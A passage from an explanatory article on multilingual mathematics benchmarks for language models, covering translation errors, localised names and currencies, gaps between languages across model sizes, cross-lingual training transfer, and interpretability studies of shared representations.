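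A cleaner test would retranslate all 250 questions, whether or not the models had solved them, or have bilingual reviewers check a random sample without knowing the results. Enevoldsen and colleagues generated 20 versions of each problem, gave them to Claude Opus 4.8, and manually reviewed its reasoning on every problem it got wrong to see where it had failed. If a translation was at fault, a native speaker corrected it. With this method, a person judges whether the question is faulty, rather than relying on the models' next attempt, but still only the failures are rechecked.

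### Money, units and names

An accurate translation can still describe a setting that is foreign to its readers. For example, a problem in the German version of MGSM gives the price of glasses in US dollars. Azime, Belay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Culture Gap*, found that about 86% of the test questions in AfriMGSM, which extends MGSM to African languages, contain at least one personal name, organization or currency.

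A translator can often change the unit without changing the arithmetic, for example by having a car drive 60 kilometers instead of 60 miles. But converting two miles to feet requires multiplying by 5,280, while converting two kilometers to meters requires multiplying by 1,000, which is easier. A problem about quarters and dimes has no exact equivalent in euros because there is no 25-cent euro coin. Dobler and colleagues therefore allowed local references only where they did not affect the logic of the problem.

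Azime and colleagues automated the swapping. In one example, Mandy owes Benedict $100 at 2% monthly interest and pays after three months. A language model lists the names and currencies, a program replaces them from a database that volunteers compiled for each language, and the model then writes the Swahili version, modeled on the existing translation. Mandy becomes Camari, Benedict becomes Julani, and the debt becomes 100 shillings. Automatic checks confirm that the old names are gone and that the text has otherwise changed little. If a check fails, the old translation stays. Keeping the numbers the same preserves the arithmetic but not the realism, since 100 Kenyan or Tanzanian shillings are worth less than a dollar.

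Most of the models they tested did worse on the localized questions, with GPT-4o mini's score falling by up to 9%. Translated benchmarks might therefore overstate models' ability by keeping familiar American names, but the evidence is mixed. When the researchers put the African names and currencies into the English questions, GPT-4o mini and LLaMA-3-70B did better than on the originals, and Aya-expanse-32b did worse. They also asked for only the final number, and small changes easily cause errors when a model cannot write out its steps. To separate such effects, Xu and colleagues made one version of each problem with new names, one with new numbers and one with both.

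### Problems written in the target language

Researchers can avoid translation errors by having native speakers write new problems. *MultiNRC* (Fabbri, Mares and colleagues), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, contains 1,055 questions written in French, Spanish and Chinese. Some test grammar, wordplay or knowledge of local customs, and 261 are mathematics problems with a cultural element.

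One of the Spanish problems shows what that can mean. A refrigerator in Tijuana costs "20 milagritos", tax included. The buyer makes twelve monthly payments, each equal to the tax in the price, and gets back the tax on the total. How much does she pay in the end? The stored answer, $16,355.56, follows if "20 milagritos" is slang for 20,000 pesos and the tax is the 8% charged near the US border, not the 16% charged in most of Mexico:

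- Tax in the price: 20,000 − 20,000 / 1.08 = 1,481.48
- Twelve payments: 12 × 1,481.48 = 17,777.78
- Refund: 8% of 17,777.78 = 1,422.22
- Final cost: 17,777.78 − 1,422.22 = 16,355.56

The arithmetic is easy, and the rest of the difficulty is Mexican. An English version that says "20,000 pesos" removes part of it.

Fabbri and colleagues translated the mathematics and customs questions into English, the reverse of the usual direction. Averaged over 14 models, mathematics scores were higher in English by 19.1 points for questions translated from Spanish, 12.5 for Chinese and 1.0 for French. The researchers think models retrieve the relevant facts more reliably in English. In one case, OpenAI's o3 got the value of a coin wrong in the French question but right in the English version.

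Their way of choosing questions probably exaggerates this advantage. They kept a question only if at least three of five leading models had failed it in its original language. Models sometimes fail by bad luck, so some of the questions they kept look harder in the original than they are. The English versions were not filtered this way. (The Google team's repair had the opposite effect, since it changed translations until the models succeeded.) The filter is unlikely to explain all of the Spanish result, though, because it applied equally to French, where English gave almost no advantage.

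Peñaloza Perez, Lopez Orozco and colleagues (2025), in *AI4Math*, wrote 105 university-level problems in Spanish and translated them into English with DeepL, followed by a bilingual review. They found no significant difference between the languages for five of six models, but GPT-4o solved 56 problems in Spanish and only 42 in English (p = 0.008). This result is less reliable than it looks. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o solved 39 in Spanish and 48 in English, and correcting for all twelve comparisons between the languages with Holm's procedure would raise the p-value of 0.008 to about 0.10.

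Even in this small set, writing the problems natively did not guarantee good items. One of the four sample problems in the paper places two squares side by side on the diameter of a semicircle, each with a corner on the arc, and asks for their total area. The diameter is 10, so the radius is 5. If the squares have sides x and y and meet at a distance t from the center, then

> (t − x)² + x² = 25 and (t + y)² + y² = 25

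Subtracting one equation from the other gives t = x − y, and substituting this into the first gives x² + y² = 25. The stored answer is 40, which is twice the area of the largest single square that fits into the semicircle. The English version also adds a condition missing from the Spanish, that a corner of each square lies at the center. This makes the squares equal and the problem much easier, so the two versions are not equivalent even though they have the same correct answer.

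The stored answer to another sample is also wrong. The problem is to find the weight of the heaviest cylinder that can be cut from a sphere of weight p. The correct answer is p/√3, or about 0.58p, but the key gives 3p/(4√2), or about 0.53p, which is the weight of a cylinder whose height equals its diameter. A model that solves either problem correctly is marked wrong in both languages.

The greater drawback of native problems is that they have no parallel version unless someone translates them, and some can't be translated. One French riddle in *MultiNRC* asks why a Norman and a Breton are arguing. They want to know who owns "mon chien Michel" (my dog Michel), which sounds like Mont Saint-Michel, the island abbey that both regions claim. The pun doesn't work in English, so the riddle can't be translated. *MultiNRC* has no English versions of its wordplay and grammar questions, which make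 up 475 of its 1,055 questions. The models averaged 29.8% on the French mathematics questions and 18.7% on the Spanish ones, but this difference doesn't measure a language gap because the questions aren't parallel. For someone who wants to use a model in Mexico, the score on native Spanish problems is still more useful than a score on translated ones.

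## What translated mathematics tests show across human languages

The strongest models of 2025 solve nearly every MGSM question in every language, so the test's school arithmetic can't show whether models do worse in some languages than in others when the mathematics is difficult. Newer benchmarks use harder problems, and some cover many more languages.

*PolyMath* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has 500 problems in four levels of 125 each. The lowest level comes from MGSM. The highest contains Olympiad problems and 25 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which experts wrote to be extremely hard for AI. *PluraMath* translates the same problems into 18 more languages, from Hindi to Lower Sorbian, which about 7,000 people speak. *MMATH* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) draws mostly on the MATH competition problems. *MathMist* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2025) uses school textbooks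 from Bangladesh, and *M3Kang* (Torres-Camps, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, 2026) uses the Kangaroo, a multiple-choice contest for pupils in which many questions have a diagram.

| Benchmark | Problems | Source | Languages | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyMath | 500 | MGSM, exams, contests up to the International Olympiad | 18 | GPT-4o drafts, corrected by language experts |
| PluraMath | The same 500 | PolyMath | 18 more | Machine drafts, corrected by native speakers |
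| MMATH | 374 | 311 from MATH, 45 from AIME, 18 from a Chinese Olympiad | 10 | GPT-4 drafts, reviewed by three models and then by people |
| MathMist | 1,445 | Secondary-school textbooks | 13 | Bangla and English from the textbooks, the rest by models with expert checks |
| M3Kang | 1,747 | Contest papers from Catalonia, 2007–2024 | 108, of which 16 tested | Machine translation with an automatic filter |

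### Gaps shrink as models grow

Wang and colleagues combine PolyMath's four levels into one score, in which each level counts twice as much as the one below it:

> (low + 2 × medium + 4 × high + 8 × top) / 15

The leaderboard on the website of Qwen's *PolyMath* lists 44 models, all tested before May 2025. Alibaba's own Qwen3-235B led with an average of 54.6 over the 18 languages, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 52.2. Both solved only about 40% of the problems at the top difficulty level. Newer models have replaced all of these, but the leaderboard is still useful because it includes one family of models in many sizes. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, its adjustable values.

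| Model (reasoning version) | English | Swahili | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47.3 | 24.4 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 48.9 | 37.2 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.0 | 43.7 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.8 | 50.5 | 5.3 |

The smallest model in the table, with 4 billion parameters, scores nearly as high as the 32-billion-parameter model in English but 19 points lower in Swahili.

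Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one, can have a similar effect. DeepSeek-R1 scored 47.4 in English and 43.3 in Telugu. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 46.9 in English and 17.0 in Telugu.

M3Kang has the same pattern. Each question has five possible answers, so guessing gives 20%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with languages grouped by how common they are on the internet:

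| Model | English | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.4 | 76.2 | 75.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.1 | 63.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o | 43.7 | 41.5 | 36.7 |
| Kimi-Thinking-2506 | 50.5 | 45.8 | 24.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 | 32.1 | 22.0 |

Gemini performs almost equally well across languages. Kimi, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beats GPT-4o in English but does little better than guessing in low-resource languages.

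The Catalan mathematical society also supplied the 2024 results of more than 68,000 pupils aged 10 to 18, which help show how large Kimi's drop is. On the seventh of the eight grade levels, Kimi would have scored higher than 95% of pupils in English, but higher than only 18% in low-resource languages. The comparison is rough because pupils found questions with diagrams easier than questions in words alone, whereas the models found them harder. A model's rank therefore depends partly on how many diagrams a test contains. On the lowest level, which has many diagrams, Kimi reached only the 47th percentile even in English.

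For the strongest models, the remaining gaps between languages are small enough that chance matters. One top-level PolyMath problem is worth 0.43 points, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 5.1-point gap between English and Swahili equals about 12 such problems. The leaderboard also gives each model's range, the difference between its scores in its best and worst languages. With 18 languages, some scores will be high or low by luck, so the range exaggerates real differences. OpenAI's o1 has a range of 10.2 points, but it scored higher in Swahili (38.7) than in English (36.9), and its best language was Russian.

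MMATH's scores are even noisier because Luo and colleagues give each source equal weight when averaging results. The 18 Chinese Olympiad problems count as much as the 311 from MATH, so one Olympiad problem can move a score by more than a point. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model they tested, scored 82.2 in English, 83.7 in Portuguese and 73.8 in Korean. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 45.4 in English and 28.1 in Thai.

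In MathMist, changing the prompt can remove or reverse the gap between Bangla and English scores, so results from a single prompt can be misleading. Without instructions on how to work, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite solved 75.1% of the problems in Bangla and 62.2% in English. When Sobhani and colleagues told it to reason step by step, it solved 71.4% in Bangla and 71.6% in English. The same change took Qwen3-8B from an 11.7-point advantage in Bangla to a 3.7-point advantage in English.

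Their pass@3 scoring, which counts a problem as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, can also hide gaps between languages. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each problem in English and a 60% chance in Swahili, three independent attempts would raise its expected scores to 99.2% and 93.6%, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 5.6.

### GPT-5.4 and the short answers

*PluraMath* tested 27 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. GPT-5.4 averaged 16.2 points in four high-resource languages and 15.7 in the 18 new ones, and scored 15.0 even in Lower Sorbian. Across all 27 models, the average gap between the two groups of languages was 2.15 points. It was smallest for Greek and Polish (0.67) and largest for Amharic and Chuvash (4.86).

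The score of 16 is far below the 52.2 that the older Gemini 2.5 Pro reached on PolyMath, so the half-point gap may be weaker evidence of transfer than it seems. The test conditions explain much of the difference from the PolyMath score. The team allowed one attempt and capped each reply, including reasoning, at 2,000 tokens (word pieces), which is very little for an Olympiad problem. In a manual check of selected models, many failed to finish their reasoning within the limit.

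For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an answer in the required format only about a quarter of the time and scored about 6 points in both groups of languages. A model that solved all the low-level problems, which make up a quarter of the test, and no others would score 100 / 15, or 6.7 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash was therefore probably solving school arithmetic and running out of space on the rest. GPT-5.4 always answered in the required format, but all its points could have come from the two lower levels, which are worth 20 points together. Its tiny gap between the two language groups is good evidence about easier problems in rare languages but weak evidence about hard ones.

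Kang and colleagues had the same problem in their study of PolyMath and left out the top difficulty level, because a gap between languages cannot show up when all the scores are low. That level carries more than half the weight in the combined score.

### The language of the question and the language of the trace

Many reasoning models write their reasoning in English whatever the language of the question, so researchers measuring how well a model reasons in Thai have to make it write its reasoning in Thai.

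Instructing a model in the prompt to reason in another language is often not enough. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a study of Japanese, found that models reverted to English.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) therefore combines the instruction with a prefix at the start of the trace, such as "By request, I will begin to think in English". The model continues from the prefix and usually stays in that language.

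*Beyond Input Understanding* (2026) separately varies the language of the question and the language of the reasoning trace on PolyMath. Using English for both gave the best results in most comparisons. Qwen3-4B, for example, solved 53.6% of the medium-level problems this way. Asking the question in another language could lower accuracy, but the language of the trace also had a large effect. Accuracy fell on harder problems in every setting, and much more steeply when the trace was in a low-resource language.

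The gap between languages may be wider on hard problems because they take more steps. If a model gets each step right 99.5% of the time in English and 98% of the time in Swahili, it will get a five-step solution right 97.5% of the time in English and 90.4% in Swahili, a gap of 7 points. For a thirty-step solution, the rates are 86.0% and 54.5%, a gap of more than 31 points. A gap on easy problems may therefore greatly understate the gap on hard ones.

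Luo and colleagues measured what it costs to keep a model in the question's language. They compared an ordinary prompt in that language with three alternatives. One asked the model to think in English and answer in the language of the question. Another started the trace with a typical opening word in the question's language, the equivalent of "Okay" or "Alright". The last started it with the question restated. The table shows average accuracy over the ten languages and, in brackets, the share of answers in the language of the question:

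| Method | Distilled Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 67.0 (45%) | 74.7 (59%) |
| Think in English, answer in the question's language | 68.8 (75%) | 75.3 (68%) |
| Opening word in the question's language | 57.1 (97%) | 72.5 (96%) |
| Question restated in its own language | 57.6 (98%) | 72.3 (98%) |

With the ordinary prompt, the distilled model gave more than half its answers in the wrong language, a fault known as off-target generation. A smaller distilled model tended to answer Thai questions in Chinese. A user who reads only Thai can't follow such a solution, but the grading script marks it correct if the number is right. The 67.0 therefore measures how well the model understands questions in ten languages, with much of the reasoning in English or Chinese.

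Making the distilled model think in the question's language lowered its score by about 10 points on average, and in Japanese the score fell from 60.3 to 37.9. The same intervention in English lowered the score by only 1.7 points, so the inserted word itself does little harm. QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model of the same size, lost only about 2 points. Luo and colleagues suggest that its training included reasoning in several languages. The size of the drop thus depends heavily on training, not only on model size.

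They also compared accuracy on problems where the model happened to think in the question's language with accuracy on problems where it did not. One small model solved none of the Arabic problems it thought about in Arabic and 44% of the others. This comparison is much weaker evidence, because the model may switch languages more often on certain kinds of problem, and some groups may contain very few problems.

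The MathMist experiments changed the language of the solution instead. When GPT-OSS-20B had to solve problems in one language and write the solution in another, its score fell from 77.6% to 73.3%. Smaller models' scores fell more, and their Bangla reasoning often broke down into a mixture of languages.

Part of the gap between languages comes from difficulty understanding the question. When Torres-Camps and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B an English machine translation alongside each question, its gap between high-resource and low-resource languages shrank from 12.3 points to 3.1. Kang and colleagues also found that most of the gap on easy problems came from understanding, but their models were already thinking mostly in English. A model that has to think in Swahili has difficulty both understanding the question and reasoning in that language.

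Models sometimes reason better in a language other than English. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that thinking in German helped models answer German questions from German documents supplied with the prompt. In one case an English trace led to the answer "Sudask", without the umlaut, while a German trace kept the correct "Südask". A mathematics problem is a few sentences long, so a model loses little by translating it into English, but translating pages of German evidence gives it many more chances to lose a detail.

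### Reading the instructions is not enough

These benchmarks all contain the same problems in different languages. For *Terminal-Bench-LILT*, Kim, Uhlig and colleagues (2026) instead had native speakers write 300 programming tasks, 30 in each of ten languages, about problems that arise in their own countries. One task requires a program that breaks Czech sentences into lines. Czech typography does not allow a line to end with a one-letter preposition such as "k" or "s". The instructions give a few such rules as examples, but the tests check the others too, because a Czech programmer would be expected to know or find them.

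The best of six models, GPT-5.5, passed 63.1% of its attempts. To test whether the language of the instructions was the obstacle, the researchers translated the instructions into English for three languages and three models, leaving the data and tests unchanged. The pass rate changed by at most 7 points, or about two of the 30 tasks in each language, and by less than 5 points in six of the nine comparisons.

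The models could evidently read the instructions, but they lacked local knowledge or didn't apply it without a reminder. An English translation can't supply a rule that the original leaves unstated. Translated mathematics items rarely require such knowledge, so a tiny gap between languages on them doesn't mean a model is equally useful in every country.

Kim and colleagues also compared 19 of their hard tasks with 19 hard tasks from the original, English-only Terminal-Bench. With reasoning switched on, three models passed 60.0% to 65.3% of attempts on the English tasks and only 10.5% to 35.8% on the researchers' own. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the method for selecting the researchers' tasks favoured low scores. They labelled a task of their own as hard if six models, including these three, together passed fewer than a third of the attempts, whereas the English tasks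 already had their labels from the original benchmark. The two sets also contain different tasks, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from local knowledge and how much from ordinary programming.

### How much could translation errors explain?

Machine translation errors are most common in the languages where models score worst, so they can easily be mistaken for a weakness of the model. Wang and colleagues had experts check GPT-4o's draft translations for PolyMath. The experts found content errors in at most 1.6% of the French problems at each difficulty level, but in 15% to 20% of the Swahili problems above the lowest level. They corrected the errors they found, at about eight problems an hour.

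The *PluraMath* team found some surviving errors, including a German problem about someone who works "35 weeks per week", a Russian one that asks for a salary without saying that it means the annual salary, and a Spanish entry that contains Vietnamese text. The team also reported three stored English answers as wrong, but only one is. In one of the other two problems, a neighborhood has 60 dogs, two cats for every dog, and twelve fewer rabbits than dogs and cats combined. That makes 60 + 120 + 168 = 348 pets, as PolyMath had it, not 195. In the other, the stored minimum of 729 for aᵃ × bc is correct, but the team seems to have read the expression as a raised to the power abc.

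A simple calculation limits how much of a gap such errors can cause. Suppose that a share x of the Swahili problems are so badly translated that no model can solve them, and that Swahili is otherwise no obstacle. A model's Swahili score is then (1 − x) times its English score. For Gemini 2.5 Pro,

> 49.4 = (1 − x) × 54.5, so x = 9.4%

Translation could explain Gemini's whole gap only if the experts missed about half of GPT-4o's errors. That is unlikely, but they may have missed enough to explain part of it.

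For Qwen3-4B, the same calculation gives 48% as the share of unsolvable problems, which is impossible if Gemini lost only 9% on the same problems. If 9.4% were unsolvable, Qwen3-4B would lose 4.4 points, leaving more than 18 points of its 22.9-point drop unexplained. The estimate ignores strong models' ability to guess what a faulty question means, so such questions may account for somewhat more of the small model's drop.

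M3Kang allows a similar check. It includes only translations that passed a back-translation filter, about 59% of the possible ones. The filter may favor problems with simple wording. Gemini 2.5 Pro solves almost as many of the remaining problems in low-resource languages as in English, so few of the translations can be seriously faulty, and translation errors can't explain why Kimi's score falls by half.

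There is less reason to trust MMATH's translations. Its human reviewers changed only 3% of them, and most of the reviewers held language certificates but were not native speakers. The review took eight hours, or about 77 seconds per problem if one person checked all 374 problems in a language. The scores also raise doubts, because o3-mini scored 82.1 in Arabic but only 73.8 in Korean, which is hardly a rare language. A similar warning sign exposed the French errors in MGSM. The gap may be due to chance, since a few problems can noticeably change a score, but someone who reads Korean should check those items before anyone treats the gap as a weakness of the model.

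MathMist's most trustworthy comparison is between Bangla and English, because both versions come from the published textbooks. For the other eleven languages, one model translated the problems, another checked the translations, and experts tested them further using back-translation. Sobhani and colleagues did not test a model strong enough to show whether the translated problems are solvable, so the translations could still partly explain the low scores in Hausa and Amharic.

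## Whether a skill learned in one human language is available in others

A model that solves a problem in English but fails it in Swahili may have no method for the Swahili version, or it may have the method but be unable to access it from a Swahili question. In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues likewise ask whether facts that a model knows in one language but not in another are missing or only inaccessible in the second language.

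A model may store mathematics once and use language-specific components only to turn a question into a mathematical problem and put the solution into words. Alternatively, it may have partly separate skills for, say, English mathematics and Swahili mathematics, with some components in common. Researchers have investigated this by training models in one language and testing them in others, and by examining the models' internal calculations.

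### Training in one language, testing in eleven

Yang and colleagues first tested 13 open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that already specialized in reasoning, mostly in English. The four benchmarks were 500 problems from MATH, the 2024 and 2025 AIME papers, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 very hard multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o had translated them into ten other languages. A high score in English did not reliably predict high scores in the other languages. One 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 86.2% of the MATH problems in English but 18.4% in Swahili.

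These models differ in too many ways to tell what caused their different results, so Yang and colleagues also trained a single model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 1,000 English problems by two methods. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate written solutions, raised its English score on MATH from 74.8% to 76.8% but lowered its average in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu from 27.4% to 22.1%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful solutions, raised both scores, to 79.2% in English and 29.5% in the other three languages. Imitation may have taught the model English phrasing along with the mathematics, since the share of its replies in the wrong language rose from 0.2% to 4.4% after supervised fine-tuning. The comparison covers only one model and one training set.

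The next table shows the percentage of MATH problems the model solved before and after reinforcement learning on the same 1,000 problems in different languages:

| Test language | Before | Trained in English | Trained in English and Russian | Trained in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74.8 | 79.2 | 78.4 | 76.8 |
| German | 56.6 | 62.2 | 65.6 | 62.2 |
| Russian | 59.6 | 61.0 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
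| Chinese | 53.0 | 53.4 | 57.8 | 59.4 |
| Bengali | 37.6 | 41.8 | 48.8 | 43.0 |
| Telugu | 26.6 | 27.4 | 33.8 | 31.0 |
| Swahili | 18.0 | 19.4 | 26.2 | 21.8 |
| Average of all eleven | 50.9 | 54.2 | 57.9 | 55.0 |

Training in English raised the score slightly in every language. The gain was 4.4 points in English and averaged 3.2 points in the other languages, so the gap between them grew from 26.3 to 27.5 points. The gains in individual languages are very uncertain. Swahili's gain of 1.4 points, for example, amounts to seven problems out of 500, with one attempt at each. For Chinese, the paper gives a score after English training of 53.4% in one place and 58.6% in another, apparently for the same model and training.

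Training in Chinese raised the average slightly more than training in English did, and English gained 2.0 points from the Chinese training. This suggests that skills can spread from languages other than English, since otherwise Chinese training should have helped the other languages much less.

Translation errors are unlikely to have produced these gains, because a faulty question is as hard after training as before, so errors would tend to hide gains. Qwen3-32B compared every translated question with its original and rated 99.2% valid, but that figure is suspiciously high given how many errors experts found in GPT-4o's Swahili drafts for PolyMath.

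### What the training adds

Some of the gain probably doesn't reflect better mathematics. Yang and colleagues gave the same English training to the base version of the model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Its average over the four benchmarks and eleven languages rose from 12.0% to 22.45%. The instruction-tuned version started at 22.45% and gained only one point. The base model may therefore have learned mainly to answer in the proper form, which the instruction-tuned version could already do.

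The clearest case is Tibetan. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B solved 0.8% of the Tibetan problems before training on 1,000 English problems and 15.0% after it. That training couldn't have taught the model Tibetan, so it must already have known some Tibetan and some mathematics. The training made it combine them, or at least present its answers properly. The score before training therefore greatly understated what the model could do in Tibetan.

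Adding a second language to the training helped more than adding English problems. The average reached 57.9% with Russian translations of the same 1,000 problems, but only 55.8% with twice as many English problems. With the Russian translations, scores in Swahili and Telugu were each more than six points higher than after training on English alone, although neither language was in the training. Russian versions of different problems scored about one point lower on average across the benchmarks than translations of the same problems, so training on the same problem in two languages seems to matter. Bengali, German or Chinese worked about as well as Russian. With seven added languages the average was 59.5%, and about 70% of the total gain came from the first.

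Another of their tests suggests that the Russian problems helped mainly by reducing the accuracy lost when replying in the language of the question. The English-trained model loses accuracy when it must do this. The model trained in English and Russian almost always replied in that language without being told to, and scored 58.4%, only 0.6 points above the English-trained model's score without a language instruction. With the instruction, the lead was 3.7 points. This is what we'd expect if the English-trained model could already do the mathematics and mainly had trouble writing its answers in the other language.

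Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does occasionally, so it can't teach a model to reason in a language it never reasons in. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* tried to make Qwen3-8B, which almost never reasoned in Japanese, do so by rewarding Japanese traces. After 15,000 training steps, only 6 of 192 traces contained any Japanese. A version of the same model that had first been trained on a large amount of additional Japanese text reasoned entirely in Japanese within a few hundred steps. This version was competitive with English reasoning on most of the English benchmarks but did worse on the Japanese versions of PolyMath and a GPQA set.

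### Finding the parameters used for mathematics

If a model stores mathematics once, the same parameters should matter for it in every language. Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, looked for them in English, German, French and Hindi, using three models with 1, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on GSM8K problems in one language and give each parameter a score: its absolute value times the size of the inputs it multiplies, summed over the problems. Parameters with high scores have a large effect on the calculation.
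2. Do the same with questions that need no mathematics, either from RACE, a reading test, or from MMLU without its quantitative subjects.
3. In each layer of the model, take the highest-scoring share of both lists, for example the top 1%, and keep the parameters that appear only in the mathematics list.
4. Repeat this for the other languages and compare the sets.

The researchers compared sets by their Jaccard similarity, the number of parameters in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Sets chosen at random in the same way would have a similarity of about 0.5% at the 1% setting. The real sets overlapped far more than chance except in the first and last few layers, and the overlap was greatest in the middle layers. The German and French sets overlapped most. English had the largest set in all three models, and Hindi generally had the smallest.

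English and Hindi overlapped less than German and Hindi did. Shomali and colleagues suggest that the non-English languages may share parameters that English doesn't use, but they point out that the measure gives lower scores to sets of unequal size. For example, if the English set had 1,000 parameters, the German and Hindi sets had 400 each, and Hindi shared 300 with each of the others, the similarity would be 300 / 1,100 = 27% for English and Hindi but 300 / 500 = 60% for German and Hindi.

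The size of a set is also hard to interpret. The method starts with the same share of parameters in every language, so a small Hindi set means the parameters important for Hindi mathematics are mostly important for Hindi reading too. That could reflect a weaker mathematical skill in Hindi, as the researchers suspect, or the demands of processing Hindi text.

### Removing them

To check that the parameters matter, the team set them to zero. With the 1% setting, the largest model's GSM8K score fell to under 2% in all four languages, from 76.5% in English. Its RACE scores fell by only 1.6 to 3.1 points. Removing random portions of a set did damage roughly in proportion to the number of parameters removed, so no small group of them was responsible.

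However, the damage may not be specific to mathematics. GSM8K requires a written solution, while RACE and MMLU only require choosing an option, and a model that can no longer write coherently might still choose well. In one of the paper's examples, a damaged model answers a German problem with "16 − 2 = 4" and then repeats its final sentence over and over. A fairer control would be a task that requires written text but no arithmetic.

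The study also lacks the most informative experiment, because the researchers removed each language's parameters and tested the model only in that language. Removing the parameters found in German and testing in French, or removing only those unique to German, would show whether the languages depend on the parameters they share.

The test data are another weakness. A translation program produced all the German, French and Hindi questions, and people checked a random sample of about 10%. Even the examples printed in the paper contain errors. In a Hindi problem about a restaurant bill, five packets of milk cost $3 in total, but the stored answer is right only if they cost $3 each. In a German problem about guessing the number of jelly beans, "a third" friend has become "one third" (*ein Drittel*). The guesses should be 80, 60 and 100, which average 80. When the researchers amplified the mathematics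 parameters, the smallest model gave guesses of 80, 100 and 120, wrongly calculated their average as 80, and was marked correct. Bad translations change the inputs used to compute the parameter scores, so some of the difference between English and Hindi may come from translation quality.

### Does the model think in English?

A language model processes a question through a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, to the next. The last layer turns these numbers into a choice of the next word. The logit lens applies this last step to earlier layers, which shows the word the model would have produced if it had stopped there. *LinguaMap* (2026) reviews several studies of this kind and concludes that models such as Llama 2 often pass through English in their intermediate layers, even when both the question and the answer are in another language.

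But an English word in the middle layers doesn't prove that the model translates into English. The logit lens can only display words from the model's vocabulary. If the hidden state represents the idea of largeness in no particular language, the closest word will probably be "large", because most of the training text was English.

Anthropic examined this more directly in 2025 by breaking hidden states down into features, patterns of activity that each respond to something recognizable. When its researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same features for smallness and for opposites became active. These activated a feature for largeness, and the model then put the result into the language of the question. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. In *On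 the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the researchers separately replaced the operation (opposite with synonym), the word (small with hot) and the output language, and the answer changed accordingly each time, though some replacements had to be about four times as strong as normal activity. This is good evidence that the model processes meaning in a shared way and handles input and output separately for each language, but only for a one-word vocabulary question, which is much simpler than a mathematics problem.

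Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested whether the shared core depends on English. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese text, varying the English share from 20% to 90%. They scored each feature from 0 (active in only one language) to 1 (equally active in all five). In the 12-layer models, scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the end. A model trained on equal amounts of the other four languages, with no English, had the same pattern. A shared core therefore doesn't require English, although a model trained mostly on English may still lean towards it. The team could also replace one output language with another by changing a few features in the final layers. These models have under 200 million parameters and don't do mathematics,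 so the results concern how languages are stored in general.

For mathematics, the best evidence comes from *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, which tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on MGSM problems in eleven languages. It cut off each reasoning trace after 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and made the model answer immediately. With no trace, the largest model still solved about a fifth of the problems in languages such as English, French and Chinese. The paper also scored hidden reasoning, giving credit for correct answers only to the extent that the answer had not yet appeared in the trace. The score was 0.53 in English and 0.51 in German, but 0.30 in Swahili and Telugu. On translated AIME problems it never exceeded 0.06 for these models, so there is hardly any hidden reasoning to compare across languages on hard problems.

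Some of these early answers came from memory. When the researchers changed one number in problems that a model had solved without a trace, it still gave the old answer about 30% of the time. (About a tenth of the changes had left the answer the same.)

Inside the models, the correct answer rose through the ranking of possible words similarly in every language. The researchers take this as a sign of a common mechanism, but the answer is a number written in the same digits each time, so the test can't detect differences in how the model handles words. In a direct comparison of hidden states, those for German, Russian and Chinese questions were closer to the English ones than those for Japanese or Telugu. German states stayed close to English even when the answer was wrong, Thai states were closer when it was right, and Swahili states were less close either way. The models seem to process languages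 with plenty of training text through something like English, but do so only weakly for other languages.

The Japanese experiment adds a detail about the exit. Using the logit lens at the start of the trace, *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* compares the Japanese-reasoning model with the model it came from. The two were similar through most layers and diverged only in the last few, where one turned to non-English words and the other to English. (The method can't tell Japanese from Chinese, which share many characters.)

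Models don't always write out their reasoning in English. In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), a test in 43 languages, Claude wrote parts of its reasoning in Russian when the question was in Kazakh. The researchers noticed only because one of them reads both languages.

### What the two possibilities predict for a translated benchmark

Some popular tests can't distinguish a shared skill from partly separate ones. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, adding the English text of the question closed most of a small model's Swahili gap. This result fits equally well with a shared skill that the model reaches more easily from English text and with a separate English skill that it can use while ignoring the Swahili.

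A gap between languages that grows with problem difficulty doesn't show whether the skill is shared either. Even if it is fully shared, a model reasoning in Swahili has to read and write Swahili at every step. Harder problems usually take more steps, so errors in handling the language can accumulate.

The predictions do differ in these cases:

| Comparison | One shared skill | Partly separate skills |
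|---|---|---|
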